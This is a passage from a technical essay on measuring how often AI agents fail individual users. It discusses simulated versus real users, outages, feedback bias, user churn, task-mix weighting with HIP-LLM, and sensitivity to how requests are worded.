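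For conversations, a tester has to keep the user's goal and way of reacting fixed, not the user's words. This requires either real people or good simulations of them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users are more uniform and cooperative than people, so simulations probably understate how much user behaviour varies. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching only the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

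### Users crossed with environments

A crossed design tests every user in every environment. For users A and B, it would give the first two columns of this table, and the third follows from how often outages happen:

| Failure probability | Service working | Outage | Average, with outages on 2% of occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 5% | 100% | 6.9% |
| User B | 40% | 100% | 41.2% |

The gap between the users is 35 points when the service works and zero during an outage. This would rarely show up in ordinary logs, because a user with 50 occasions encounters only one outage on average.

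Gupta crossed 20 tasks with three levels of rewording, two levels of injected tool faults and two agent designs, and ran each combination twice, for 480 runs per model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% when the request included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Tool faults cut success by 7.5 percentage points for the simpler agent design and 10 for the more elaborate one. The rewordings imitate some of the ways people differ, but the experiment had no users, so it cannot show how often any particular person writes like that.

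Each combination of user and environment needs more than one run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of automated training methods, crossed five reward functions with five random seeds and ran each of the 25 pairs once. This design could separate the effect of the reward function from the effect of the seed, but it could not separate their interaction from chance. A study that tried each user once in each environment would have the same limitation. If user B failed during a slow period and user A didn't, nobody could tell whether slowness is especially bad for user B or whether user B was unlucky on that attempt.

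### Fixing the environment or averaging over it

Each column of the table is a different user distribution, and which one to use depends on the purpose. An engineer studying how well the system understands people should fix the environment and read the first column, while a customer who wants to know what to expect next month needs the average. If the highest acceptable failure probability were 6%, user A would count as well served in the first column and badly served in the third.

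In symbols, let p_u(e) be the user's failure probability in environment e. Then

p_u = Σ P(e | u) × p_u(e), summed over all e

The weights used to average over environmental conditions have to be specific to each user. Suppose user C writes as clearly as user A but reaches the service through an office connection that is down 20% of the time. User C fails on 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24% of occasions. An analyst who applied the general 2% outage rate to everyone would find no difference between A and C. Lasting features of a user's environment, such as a region's poor connection or an employer's old software, therefore belong in the user distribution, and only conditions that change from one occasion to the next average out for each user.

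Many test results depend on an environment that few users share. Gupta's fault setting makes roughly 15–20% of tool calls fail, which is useful as a stress test, but the 7.5-point drop does not predict what would happen in a service whose tools fail less often. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, for example after injecting tool errors or renaming the parameters a tool expects. Converting this ratio into p_u would require knowing how often each user meets those conditions. Test environments can also be less reliable than ordinary ones. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes agents that planned their tasks correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file, while people doing the tasks rarely met unstable tools.

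### When users share an outage

If an outage hits everyone at once, users' failures are no longer independent. Take two people like user A who use the service at the same moment. If their outages were unrelated, both would fail with probability 0.069², or about 0.5%. If they share the outage, the probability is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 2.2%

That is nearly five times as high, although each person's p_u is still 6.9%. The user distribution does not show whether people fail together.

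The difference is clearer with many users. Suppose 10,000 people like user A each use the service once a day. If their outages are unrelated, about 690 of them experience a failure each day. If a shared outage instead affects everyone for one whole day in fifty, about 500 experience a failure on an ordinary day and all 10,000 do on the day of the outage. The long-run average is the same, but a support team would need very different plans.

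This also limits what a short test can establish. Testers who recruit 10,000 people for a single day will most likely measure a failure rate close to 5% and never see an outage. They would need to test on more days, because recruiting another 10,000 people that day would not help. The standard error formula given earlier assumes that different users' results are independent, so here it would greatly understate the uncertainty. Zhao recommends recording which requests shared an incident, a set of retrieved documents or a route through the provider's servers, so that an analyst can allow for the dependence.

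### Is an unclear request the system's failure?

One objection to User B's failure rate of 41.2% is that failures caused by vague requests should not count against the system. On this view, a clear request is a condition of use, like putting the right fuel in a car.

Some test designers already sort failures in this way. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of customer-service agents, classifies each failed trial as valid, caused by the user, caused by the test software, or uncertain. Some requests are impossible for any system to satisfy. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes or blurs parts of a task's instructions, every time a system finished a run without being told a constraint, it violated that constraint.

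However, excluding vague requests would remove the whole difference between our two users. On clear requests, the system fails both user A and user B 2% of the time, and only during outages. A report that treated clarity as a condition of use would therefore describe them as equally well served, even though the system fails user B on two out of five occasions.

Whether user B's vague requests fail also depends on the system. Suppose the developer teaches it to ask a question when a request is unclear, and this rescues three-quarters of the vague ones. User A's failure rate falls to 3.2% and user B's to 11.8%, though neither has changed how they write. The term "behaviour variation" identifies the source of the variation, but not who could most easily prevent the failure, which in this case is the developer.

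*AM-Bench* suggests there is room for this kind of improvement. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. A test that scores only completion would count those sensible questions as failures. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance with the constraints by 73 points, so the agents mostly went ahead and broke rules they could have asked about.

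Assigning blame case by case is also hard. One record in *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agents' failures, concerns a shopping task that asked for a black lamp when the shop sold several. The record attributes this failure to the user and lists it as the root cause. But the task's instructions did not specify which lamp, so whoever wrote the test seems to be at fault. The record also notes that the assistant changed an order too early, which locked it before the user could swap a backpack. A tally of root causes would attribute the whole episode to the user. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) deliberately generates cases in which it is unclear whether the human or the agent is responsible.

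A request that is only worded differently is an easier case, because the user has left nothing out and any resulting failure is the system's. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is not fit for real users. Zhao models this kind of variation separately, as the range of ways a group of users would express the same demand, and cites a study in which format changes that preserved the meaning moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

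For vague requests, a reasonable test is whether a competent human assistant with the same information, and free to ask questions, would have succeeded. If so, the failure is the system's; otherwise it is a condition of use. Both kinds of failure should count towards p_u, which describes what happens to the user, whoever is at fault. The failure rate on clear requests is worth reporting alongside p_u, because otherwise a vendor with many beginners among its customers would look worse than a rival with the same product and more experienced customers. Labellers should decide whether a request is vague before seeing the outcome, since almost any request can look unclear once it has failed.

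### Not knowing a user's failure probability

All four sources can make outcomes vary, whereas an assessor's ignorance of p_u affects only the assessor's forecast. Suppose an assessor knows that a new customer is like either user A or user B and thinks each equally likely. The assessor's best forecast for the next occasion is a 24% chance of failure, but the customer's actual p_u is either 6.9% or 41.2%. After enough occasions the assessor will know which, but the customer's p_u will not have changed, and whether the next request will be vague will be just as uncertain. Ending the outages would change p_u even if the assessor learned nothing.

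Zhao draws the same distinction for conventional software. Milletarì and Kundu draw it for tasks, using a distribution of success probabilities to describe real differences between tasks rather than uncertainty about any one task.

The two kinds of randomness are easy to confuse in practice because a chart of users' observed failure rates contains both. If every user were like user A and had ten occasions, about 49% of them would have no failures and the rest would have observed rates of 10% or more. The chart would show a wide spread even though every user has the same p_u. Removing this false spread requires statistical methods for estimating a distribution from few observations per user.

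## Gathering evidence from real and simulated users

Methods for estimating per-user failure rates need several judged interactions from each of many users, and no source of evidence covers them all. Deployment logs record what people really ask for, but seldom whether they got it. In experiments, testers usually know the right answers, but only because they, not the users, chose the questions. A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer or colleague. It can attempt as many tasks as the tester can pay for, but its results are evidence about real users only if they would get similar results.

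| Source | What it observes | Which of a user's occasions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs | A person's own requests over months | Those nobody judges, those the user no longer brings, and any that would have followed the user's departure |
| Experiments with people | Assigned tasks, often with known answers | The user's own tasks, and use over weeks or months |
| Simulated users | Any number of assigned tasks | All the real ones |

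### Logs and selective feedback

Of these sources, only logs capture a user's own task mix and environment, both of which affect p_u, but they usually lack the outcome. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) points out that records of real conversations contain neither the user's true intent nor a correct answer to check against, so researchers often ask a language model to judge them.

Many services rely on ratings and complaints instead, and users choose which occasions to rate. The effect is easiest to see in the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of success:

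odds among rated occasions = odds among all occasions × (share of failures rated / share of successes rated)

Suppose two users both have a failure rate p_u of 2%. One rates 30% of failures and 5% of successes, so about 11% of that user's ratings record a failure. The other rates 5% of failures and 5% of successes, so about 2% of those ratings record a failure. The gap comes entirely from their rating habits, and correcting for it requires knowing each user's habits, which nobody knows. It is better to have a judge label a random sample of every user's occasions, whether or not the user rated them.

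Logs also omit the tasks that users have learned to avoid. This avoidance lowers p_u as well as the measured rate, because p_u covers only the tasks a user brings to the system.

### Users who leave after failures

Suppose 1,000 people start using a system, 800 with a p_u of 2% and 200 with a p_u of 20%. Everyone has ten occasions a month. After each failure there is a one in four chance that the user leaves for good, and nobody new joins. These are the expected numbers:

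| | Remaining users with p_u = 2% | Remaining users with p_u = 20% | Average p_u of remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 5.6% |
| After 1 month | 761 | 120 | 4.4% |
| After 3 months | 688 | 43 | 3.1% |
| After 6 months | 592 | 9 | 2.3% |

The average more than halves in six months, although neither the system nor any user's failure probability has changed. A developer who released an update in the second month that had no effect would probably still credit it with the drop.

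Counting departures is not enough to reveal the problem. About 399 people leave in six months, and 208 of them come from the well-served group because it is much larger.

If we knew each person's p_u, including the people who left would keep the average at 5.6%. But we have to estimate p_u from their records, which are short and always end in a failure. Suppose users with a p_u of 20% all left at their first failure. Some would leave after one occasion, with a recorded failure rate of 100%, and others after ten, with a rate of 10%. The average of these individual rates would be about 40%, twice the true figure. Dividing the group's total failures by its total occasions would give the correct 20%, but only because everyone in the group has the same p_u.

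A developer can also compare successive groups of new users over their first few uses, before many have had time to leave. Inviting a random sample of former users to try more tasks would be even more informative, though those who accept may not be typical.

### ChatBench

Experimenters pay people to finish, so they can observe participants who would have given up in ordinary use. Experiments can also test whether a model's score on a standard test predicts how well people do with its help, as Chang and colleagues did in ChatBench. Their 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning. For the main study, they recruited 650 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid each $5 plus ten cents per correct answer.

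The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a subject, a batch of 12 questions and one of two models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and could write to it however they liked. Some had to attempt each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot, while others could consult it immediately. The published dataset, which includes two pilot studies, has 7,336 conversations.

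For comparison, the experimenters gave each model the full text of every question 50 times. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy and that of people using it differed by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. When it could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. If sampling error were the only source of disagreement, the correlation would have been 0.88 or higher.

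Users' effect on accuracy depended on the model. With GPT-4o, users were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 points when the models were tested alone, 9 points among people who used the chatbot immediately, and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves.

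The most important finding for per-user reporting is that people using GPT-4o gave wrong answers in more than 300 conversations about questions that the model alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors did not come from users ignoring a right answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. With Llama there were 116 such conversations, and the model had given the right answer in 23% of them.

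In most of these conversations (69% with GPT-4o), the user's first real message was not a close rephrasing of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential. A tester who saw 50 successes out of 50 would have estimated a failure rate near zero for these questions, and that estimate would have been wrong for anyone who phrased them badly. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the effects may differ in size for them.

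Chang and colleagues report results by question and subject, not by person. Individual failure rates would be imprecise anyway, since someone with a 10% chance of failing each question has a 39% chance of getting all nine right. The experimenters also chose the questions, so even exact rates would measure only how people differ on the same tasks, while p_u also depends on which tasks each person brings.

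### Newer experiments with practical tasks

Two experiments from 2026 tested AI systems on customer service instead of exam questions, and neither reports results for each person. In *Lost in Simulation*, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers of an online shop, each with four tasks randomly assigned from a pool of 18. The GPT-4o agent succeeded in 45.2% of the American conversations. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups was nearly 19 percentage points, but that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

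These are group averages, and four tasks per participant are too few to estimate individual failure rates. Even if every American participant had the same 45% chance of success on every task, about 9% would fail all four.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people attempted 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. That is barely more than one conversation per person, too few to estimate individual failure rates. But participants also judged the outcomes themselves, which logs rarely record. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so it can miss other valid ways of solving the problem. A per-user report that relied on this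 check could easily misidentify which users are badly served.

### Changing the model that plays the user

Experiments on this scale are expensive, so testers turn to simulated users. The results then depend, sometimes heavily, on which model simulates the user.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch someone use a phone and offer help unasked, for example by proposing to schedule a meeting after an email arrives. The simulated user accepts or rejects each offer. In one part of the study, the researchers ran 50 scenarios four times each with three models as the user. The table gives each assistant's success rate, followed by the share of its offers that the user accepted.

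| Assistant | User played by GPT-5-mini | User played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | User played by Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% / 79.8% | 26.0% / 49.5% | 36.5% / 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% / 70.7% | 25.0% / 34.7% | 36.5% / 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 32.9% | 44.5% / 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% / 61.6% | 13.5% / 23.9% | 11.5% / 76.4% |

Changing the user moved a single assistant's acceptance rate by up to 52 points and its success rate by up to 19. Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every user. On success rate, Claude led with the first user, tied Gemini with the second, and trailed Gemini by 8 points with the third, a gap well beyond the reported run-to-run error. Nathani and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of the assistants survives these changes is therefore roughly true for acceptance but not for success.

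The study does not show that the three models represent three kinds of real people, with Claude as the strict one and Qwen as the easygoing one, or how common such people are. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not model differences in personality or trust.

### Simulated users with personas

Other researchers try to create the differences deliberately by giving the simulated user a persona, or character profile. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, describe each persona with 23 settings. Six are demographic, twelve are traits such as patience and digital literacy, and five are emotional states that change with the situation, so a billing dispute makes the persona more frustrated. A separate setting controls how vaguely the user writes. In 49,331 simulated conversations, a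 model judge found that the agent achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time for a "budget-conscious" persona and 67.0% of the time for a knowledgeable and cooperative one, the highest rate among the eight personas.

The most interesting results combine persona and phrasing:

| Goals achieved | Simple request | Vague request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy persona | 72.1% | 54.8% | 17 points |
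| Budget-conscious persona | 58.4% | 39.1% | 19 points |
| Error-prone persona | 61.2% | 36.5% | 25 points |

In Khedar and colleagues' results, the gap between the tech-savvy and error-prone personas grows from 11 points to 18 with vagueness. This suggests that vagueness hurts some personas more than others, although the paper describes the effects of persona and vagueness as additive. An analyst who simply added the two effects would underestimate how badly the worst-served persona fares.

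Khedar and colleagues also say that the spread between personas faithfully reflects real differences in difficulty. This is hard to accept, because they wrote the profiles themselves and had not yet had people assess whether the simulated users were realistic. The spread also depends on how much random variation they added to the traits. Raising that setting from 0.05 to 0.15 roughly doubled the standard deviation of goal achievement, from 1.8 to 3.7. They chose 0.08 because it avoided near-identical conversations without making personas act out of character. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how much real customers vary.

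Personas are more convincing as experimental controls. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a simulated user's skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions, and has the user make mistakes at chosen moments, such as skipping a step in a recipe. Logs can't show how the same person would have fared with less skill. Personas can also suggest whom to recruit for a study with people. In *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulated salon professionals rated a beauty-product chatbot lower than simulated shoppers looking for everyday products did. The paper leaves calibration against human data to future work.

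### Whether simulators reproduce the spread or only the mean

Simulated users often fail to reproduce even the average success rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. This may be partly because simulated users give more information at the outset and tolerate more. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. When the researchers wrote a prompt to correct such differences, some behaviours became more like people's, but the agent's success rates with real and simulated users matched less closely.

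An average can also be about right because errors cancel. *Lost in Simulation* selected tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had failed all five runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three. Some of this mismatch between simulated and real users is probably chance, since five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. But the mismatch was much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points on average) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), and chance in choosing the tasks would affect both groups alike.

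Real conversations can help train better simulators. Before Chang and colleagues trained their simulator on ChatBench, there were far too many questions on which every simulated user succeeded. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But testing Llama without any user gave almost as high a correlation, 0.61.

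None of these comparisons can measure how widely p_u varies among real people, because each has too few occasions per person, but they can compare real and simulated behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and measured how differently the two sets were distributed, with 0 meaning identical. On coding tasks, two sets of real conversations differed by 0.028, while the best of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. It largely missed terse and commanding users and invented effusively grateful ones. Mixing its conversations with GPT-5.4's reduced the difference only to 0.226.

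*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares simulators with logs of real behaviour and likewise finds that the simulators drift towards a "positive average person" and lose rare and negative behaviour. This is worrying for per-user reporting because the impatient or confused people whom simulators leave out may well be those the system fails most.

The clearest figures on spread come from surveys. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared people's answers with those that language models predicted from descriptions of the same people. In three of four datasets, the predictions for a typical question had 49% to 63% of the standard deviation of the human answers. In the fourth, they had 99%.

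If simulators compress differences in p_u as they do in survey answers, they could hide users with unacceptably high failure rates. Suppose 80% of users have a p_u of 5% and 20% have a p_u of 30%, for an average of 10%. A simulator that kept this average but shrank each user's difference from it to 60% of its true size would give 7% and 22%. If the highest acceptable rate were 25%, 20% of real users would exceed it, but no simulated users would.

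Ahn and colleagues found that training a model on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions. Such a model might be good enough for estimating the user distribution, which doesn't depend on which person gave which answer, but it would be no use for finding the customers who need help.

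Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) argue in *CUEing User Simulators* that a simulator should reproduce when and how an agent fails with people, and they show that the most realistic-sounding simulators are not always the best at this. Their method turns a recorded conversation into instructions for a simulated user, who then attempts the same task. They report that it matches people's successes and failures better than other persona methods do. Because the instructions come from the finished conversation, they could contain hints of how it ended, a risk that the training reduces but cannot rule out. The method can also generate new users, but it draws them from a mixture in which each recorded session counts equally, so people with many sessions would count for more.

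Checks on simulated users also have gaps. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Three existing sets of quality measures each caught only five or six, and their combined scores favoured simulated users told to accept broken work. A simulator with that fault would hide failures that a per-user report needs to count. The paper's proposed measures caught all ten faults, but its 351 real sessions come from 348 people, so the data can't show whether a simulator makes the same person run into trouble consistently across sessions.

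### More users or more occasions per user

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between recruiting more people and observing each for longer. For estimating the user-weighted average, the standard error formula from the previous section gives the answer. If recruiting a user costs c_u and each occasion costs c_o, the best number of occasions per user is

n = √[(c_u / c_o) × (mean of p_u(1 − p_u) / Var(p_u))]

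In the earlier population, half the users are like user A (p_u = 6.9%) and half are like user B (41.2%), so the variance within users is about 5.2 times the variance between them. If recruiting a user costs $10 and each occasion costs $2, the formula gives n = √(5 × 5.2), or about five occasions per user.

Five occasions are far too few to judge an individual user. The last column of the next table is for an analyst who knows there are only these two types and assigns each user to the type that better fits their results. The budget is $10,000.

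| Occasions per user | Users | Standard error of the average | Users assigned to the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833 | 1.5 points | 33% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.1 points | 18% |
| 20 | 200 | 1.4 points | 2.5% |
| 50 | 90 | 1.9 points | under 1% |

For a per-user report, 20 occasions seem much better than five, since the average becomes only slightly less precise. Real users don't fall into two known types, so the true error rates would be higher.

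Sampling far fewer users makes it more likely that the sample will miss the people the system always fails, which the table does not show. If the system always fails 2% of people, as system B does, a sample of 90 users has a 16% chance of including none of them. With 200 users that chance is below 2%.

Testing in two stages can stretch the budget. The tester might give 400 people five occasions each, for $8,000. About 100 of them would have exactly one failure, which fits user A and user B almost equally well, and the remaining $2,000 would buy each of those people ten more occasions. The analyst would then assign about 8% of the 400 to the wrong type, against 11% if everyone had seven occasions from the start. (This assumes that bringing people back costs nothing extra.)

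The extra occasions should cover different tasks. In Ahn and colleagues' surveys, people's stable differences on particular questions accounted for about 8.5 times as much variance as their general tendency to answer high or low. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, an evaluator who watched someone attempt one task 20 times would learn little about how that person fares on others. Repeating a few tasks is still worthwhile because it shows how much of a person's result is luck. Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from luck only because one of their surveys asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart.

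Simulated conversations are cheap, but running more of them only makes the estimate for simulated users more precise. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agent's success rate on those tasks is 14 percentage points lower with people than with simulated users, the tester can subtract 14 points from the simulated average. Correcting the spread in failure rates across users would require testing the same people more than once, so some of the money for human testing should go towards inviting participants back.

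## Estimating a user's failure rate from the tasks they bring

Most users will never have twenty judged occasions. For someone with a short history, or none, an analyst can estimate p_u indirectly by measuring how often the system fails at each kind of task, then weighting those rates by how often the user brings each kind:

p_u = Σ w_u(d) × r(d), summed over all kinds of task d

Here w_u(d) is the share of user u's tasks that are of kind d, and r(d) is the system's failure rate on tasks of that kind. A developer can measure r(d) once, in tests with known answers, and reuse it for every user. The developer then needs only each user's task mix, which it can find without knowing whether any of the user's occasions succeeded.

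### Two reading tests and two users

Test results from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how much the mix can matter. They gave four models two sets of reading questions: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions, so its failure rates were 9.1% and 44.8%. If 90% of a user's tasks are like BoolQ and 10% are like RACE-H,

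p_u = 0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 44.8% = 12.7%

For a user with the opposite mix, p_u is 41.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so its failure rates for these users would be 10.6% and 15.4%. GPT-4o did slightly better on BoolQ, but it would be the better choice only for someone with at least 97% of their tasks resembling BoolQ.

These mixes are illustrative rather than measured, and both models are now old. The paper's description of one chart ranks GPT-4o second of four on RACE-H, but its table of results puts the model last by a wide margin. The calculations above use the table, which agrees with the paper's analysis of task mixes.

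The indirect method can be much more precise than counting failures. Suppose an analyst has 20 occasions from the user with the 90/10 mix. Counting that user's failures gives an estimate of p_u with a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. If the analyst instead sorts the 20 occasions by kind and applies GPT-4o's known failure rates, the standard error is 2.4 points, because the estimate no longer depends on which of the 20 occasions happened to fail. This gain requires that the test rates apply to this user, which they may not.

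### When the task mix is uncertain

A short log gives only a rough idea of what a user will ask for next. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put bounds on each share. If M logged tasks include m of kind d, then

lowest share = m / (M + s)

highest share = (m + s) / (M + s)

The number s sets how cautious the bounds are. The lower bound is calculated as if there were s extra tasks, none of kind d, and the upper bound as if all s were of kind d.

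If s = 2 and a GPT-4o user has ten logged tasks, one of them like RACE-H, then tasks of that kind make up between 8% and 25% of the user's tasks, and p_u is between 12.1% and 18.0%. With 100 logged tasks, ten of them like RACE-H, the range for p_u narrows to 12.6–13.3%. The range for the ten-task log is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in which ten tasks the user brought. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for one task in ten runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%, which would put p_u between 9% and 25%.

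The kinds of task must also be recognisable from the request. Tunctürk and colleagues tested models that read web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard statements, and they sorted the pages by whether the correct answer had one statement or several. Nobody could sort a log of real requests that way without already knowing the answers. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using something visible in the input instead, such as the size of the molecule.

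### HIP-LLM step by step

HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, combines task-mix weighting with a careful treatment of limited test data. Its four steps are described here in terms of failures, although the paper uses successes.

HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy of domains and subdomains. The study's two domains are coding, split into basic Python and data-science problems, and reasoning, split into BoolQ and RACE-H. HIP-LLM treats results in one subdomain as informative about the other subdomain in the same domain, but not about the other domain.

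**Estimate each subdomain's failure rate.** Let μ be the failure rate that the analyst expects in the domain, and let ν say how closely its subdomains cluster around μ. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a subdomain is

(failures + μ × ν) / (tests + ν)

If μ is 10% and ν is 30, a subdomain with 3 failures in 10 tests gets an estimate of 15%, and one with 300 failures in 1,000 tests gets 29.4%. The fewer tests a subdomain has, the more its estimate moves from its observed failure rate towards the domain's average. In practice μ and ν are unknown, so HIP-LLM averages over their plausible values, given all the results in the domain.

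**An analyst can use a set of priors.** A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed before the tests. Different analysts could defend different priors, so HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many of them and reports the lowest and highest results. As a simpler example than HIP-LLM's, suppose a system fails 2 of 10 tests, and each prior adds one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes to those results. The estimated failure rate is then between 21% and 36%, depending on the prior. With 200 failures in 1,000 tests, the range is 20.0% to 20.2%, so the choice of prior makes little difference.

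Turning an opinion into a set of priors takes care. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, but the ranges the assessor chooses to express this belief also allow an expected rate of 67%.

HIP-LLM weights the subdomains within each domain, and then the domains, by the task mix. It also calculates the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure by averaging (1 − p_u)^n over the possible values of p_u. Suppose p_u is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. The chance of ten failure-free tasks is then 23%, slightly more than the 20% calculated from the average p_u of 15%.

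Predicting over more tasks widens both the differences between users and the uncertainty in each prediction. At the failure rates calculated above, and if each task starts in a fresh session, the GPT-4o user with mostly BoolQ-like tasks has a 26% chance of ten successes in a row, and the user with the opposite mix has a 0.5% chance. When Tunctürk and colleagues applied HIP-LLM to the chemical pages, they estimated GPT-5-mini's failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%, which gives a chance of ten failure-free tasks between 69% and 99.5%.

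The chemical pages also show that when subdomains share information, results in one affect the upper bound for another. GPT-5-mini and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both had no failures in 20 runs on pages with one hazard statement. Yet the upper bound on the failure rate for those pages was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen, because Qwen had failed in 30 of 70 runs on pages with several statements, while GPT-5-mini had failed in none.

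Repeated runs are again a poor substitute for different tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues tested only nine substances, running each about ten times per model. When they counted each substance once instead of counting every run separately, the upper bound on GPT-5-mini's overall failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

There is little evidence so far that HIP-LLM gives more accurate estimates than simpler methods. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared it with three of them on simulated data, where the true answer was known. With small samples, all four methods came within about 1.6 percentage points of the truth. With large samples, HIP-LLM's error was smaller when it used the wrong task mix than when it used the right one. Two of its large-sample median estimates also fall below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the table probably contains a mistake. The stronger argument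 for HIP-LLM is that it keeps test results separate from assumptions about use, so an analyst can change the task mix without repeating the tests.

### Different wordings of the same task

The formula so far gives the same p_u to any two people with the same task mix, even if one writes careful paragraphs and the other types three words. Zhao adds a second distribution, K_u(x | d), which describes how often a group of users u would express task d with the wording x. The failure rate on a task then depends on the group:

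r_u(d) = Σ K_u(x | d) × r(x), summed over all wordings x of task d

Suppose a system fails on 2% of fully worded requests and 20% of terse versions of the same requests. A group that writes tersely 10% of the time would have a failure rate of 3.8%, and a group that does so 80% of the time would have a rate of 16.4%. A tester who used only fully worded requests would report 2% for both groups.

Zhao requires that every wording express the same request and have the same acceptable answers, and that the frequencies come from evidence about how people write, such as their own edits and rephrasings. If the task categories already separate terse requests from full ones, counting the difference again in K_u would be a mistake. When the frequencies are unknown, Zhao suggests taking the worst case over a plausible set of them. In the example, an analyst who knew only that a group was terse between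 10% and 80% of the time would report a failure rate of up to 16.4%.

Testing a system by repeating a single prompt makes it look more dependable than it is for people who rephrase. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording a question with asking it again in the same words, using settings meant to minimise randomness. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while answers to different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording five times, lowered the models' reliability scores by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised their scores for what they could achieve in at least some attempts.

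*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes in prompts lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested, and that leading commercial models were also susceptible.

But for some combinations of model and task, changing the instructions barely affects accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models answered 97% to 99% of questions from the US law-school admission test correctly, whether they received no special instructions, an expert persona or a strict answer format. The questions themselves were professionally written, so the experiment is weak evidence about users who write their questions badly.

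Assuming that each user has one writing style may be too simple. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people phrase requests differently for different types of task, and that the size of this effect varies greatly between types. Someone who is terse when asking for code may write at length when asking for personal advice, so it makes sense that K_u depends on the task.

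### Coarse categories and untested tasks

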